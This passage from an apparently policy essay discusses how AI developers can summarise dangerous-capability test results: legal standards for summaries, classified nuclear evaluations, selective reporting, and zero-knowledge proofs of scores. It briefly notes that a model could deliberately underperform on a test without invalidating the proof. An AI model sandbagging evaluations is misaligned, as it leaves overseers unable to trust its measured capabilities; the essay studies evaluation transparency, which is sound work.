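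| Substance | As above. Biologists with doctorates solved 45 per cent, so we set the threshold slightly lower, before the test. Outside virologists wrote the tasks and checked the answers. We switched off the model's safeguards but did not let it search the web. On a second secret test of the same skills, it solved 9 of 20 tasks. A redacted sample task is attached. | Object that real users can search the web. Point out that the model passed the threshold on the second test. Try similar tasks on the public model. |

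The ranges in the second version hide the exact figures but still show the problem. Whichever score and number of tasks a reader picks from them, the upper end of the interval is between 42 and 50 per cent. With a slightly wider range, such as "between 25 and 35 per cent", a reader who assumed 25 per cent of 45 tasks would get an upper end of 39 per cent and might wrongly think the model was safely below the threshold. A developer that uses ranges should therefore check that they lead readers to the same conclusion as the exact figures. In this example, publishing the exact figures would not expose any of the tasks, so the developer would need a good reason to withhold them.

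The bare conclusion would fail every legal test that courts have applied to summaries, since readers could do no more with it than MB could. The second version might satisfy the European requirement to disclose the essence of the grounds. It would probably fail the British test of effective instructions, because a specialist could criticise the size of the safety test but not its method, and the method was the problem with the o3 result. The third version would pass the British test, and probably also the trade officials' test of a reasonable understanding of the substance.

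Even the third version might not satisfy the American rule for criminal trials, which requires a summary to be substantially as useful to the defence as the original. For example, three of the official answers might be wrong, and only a specialist who read the actual tasks could discover this. The public should therefore get at least the third version, and a reviewer with access to the tasks should check them.

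A threshold of 40 per cent also means little unless the developer explains why that score marks the point of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which nobody can measure. Readers may be unable to judge a conclusion based on such a threshold, even if the developer describes its test perfectly.

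A summary also cannot make a test more informative than it was. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that people can learn much from results outside the specific settings of the test.

### Classified nuclear tests

The developer in the example knows what happened in its own test, but a developer may not know this when the test concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, said that the US National Nuclear Security Administration ran the tests for nuclear risks and gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic was therefore relying on a gist when it released the model. It did not publish the results, so the public learned little more than that the tests took place.

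The government has good reasons for this secrecy. The questions may themselves contain nuclear secrets, and a list of the ones the model answered correctly could show a weapons programme where the model would be useful. Even a simple verdict may cause trouble, because if the agency publicly cleared every harmless model, people would take its silence about another as a sign of danger. In the same way, if police always said when someone was not an informer, their refusal to comment on someone else would suggest that the person was one.

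The agency could avoid this by publishing the same facts about every model, whatever the result. It could give the version tested, the test dates, the approximate number of tasks, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the agency received all the access it asked for. It could also say whether the developer had met all its conditions for release. These facts would show readers if the agency had tested an old version or had only two days for testing, though they would not give the substance of the results.

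A developer that can publish no more than this should not cite the test as evidence that its model is safe. Instead, it should assume the model could help with nuclear weapons, and should rely on safeguards it can describe, such as the filter that Anthropic built with the agency. The classified test would still be useful, because a bad result could stop the release or lead to stronger safeguards.

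Secret review should also work better for a test of nuclear risks than it does for a suspect. Most people qualified to criticise such a test probably have a security clearance already or could get one. A second cleared team, independent of the one that wrote the test, could therefore supply much of the criticism that publication would bring. It could not do the same for tests of whether a model deceives its users, because useful criticism of those might come from almost any researcher.

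Existing guidance helps little with tests of this kind. ISED describes three audiences for test results: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need full details to fix its model. But in the nuclear tests, the government knows more than the developer. An international network of government institutes issued guidance on evaluations in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026), but it covers only automated tests. It leaves out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and tests of models that act on their own.

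### Hazardous details, training to the test and selective reporting

Developers can fairly object that a summary might help people who want to misuse the model. An overall score seldom would, but a breakdown by stage might. If a model solved nine of ten tasks on one stage of making a weapon and none on the others, an attacker would learn from the breakdown which stage to ask about. The developer should publish the total and give the breakdown to a reviewer. McCaslin and colleagues also mention attention hazards, which arise when publicity draws malicious people to an ability they had not thought of using. This risk is a reason to word the summary soberly, but a weak reason to withhold the score of a model that anyone can try.

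Publishing questions could also let later models learn the answers. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of a test, because developers can use even the published part to generate similar questions for training. Reed and colleagues think a single sample question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. Publishing one of the 40 tasks and withholding the rest would be consistent with both positions.

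A developer can train a model on its own test even if it keeps the test secret from the public, so the summary should state whether the people who trained the model could see the tasks.

Selective reporting is harder to prevent. Suppose the developer has five different tests like the one in the example, and the model's true success rate on each is 40 per cent. The chance that the model solves 12 tasks or fewer on at least one of them is about 50 per cent (1 − 0.87⁵). The developer could publish only that test, and every figure in its summary would be accurate. McCaslin and colleagues recall a more serious case from another industry, in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients took it.

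A developer can still leave a test out under STREAM, because most of its criteria apply separately to each test in a report. It would be better for the developer to give an outsider a list of its tests and thresholds before running the tests, and then account for every item on the list. A reviewer with access to internal systems could check that the list was complete.

### What cryptographic proofs can show

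Cryptography offers a way to prove a test result without showing anyone the model or the tasks. It would work roughly like this:

1. Before the test, the developer publishes a short code calculated from the model's files. It publishes another calculated from the tasks, the marking rules and the threshold. Changing any of these would change the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the files. The developer mixes in some random data so that outsiders cannot find the threshold by trying every percentage.
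2. It runs the test.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical certificate that this model, given these tasks and marked by these rules, solved 12 of the 40. The proof reveals nothing else about the files.
4. Anyone can check the certificate against the published codes.

The developer could not then change the score, swap in easier tasks or lower its standards after seeing the result. It could even prove that the score fell between 28 and 33 per cent without revealing the exact figure. But the proof would cover only the calculation, not whether the tasks measure a dangerous ability, the official answers are right or 40 per cent is a sensible threshold. If the model deliberately did badly, or the testers gave it poor instructions, the score would be misleading but the proof would still be valid.

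A proof also cannot show that the developer ran no other tests. The developer could run five tests privately and publish a code only for the one whose result it liked. Readers would notice a missing result only if the developer had published a code for that test.

Proofs also have practical limits. Producing one takes far more computing power than running the test, which is a serious obstacle with the largest models. The marking must be automatic, so a test in which biologists grade written plans would not qualify unless readers trusted the grades. An ordinary proof would not let Anthropic and the nuclear agency keep their secrets from each other, because whoever produces it needs both the model and the tasks.

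Publishing only the codes has almost no downside, and a reviewer who later saw the files could use them to check that nobody had changed the tasks or the threshold. If large developers also published a code for the unredacted records that California requires them to keep, investigators could confirm years later that the records they were given were the originals.
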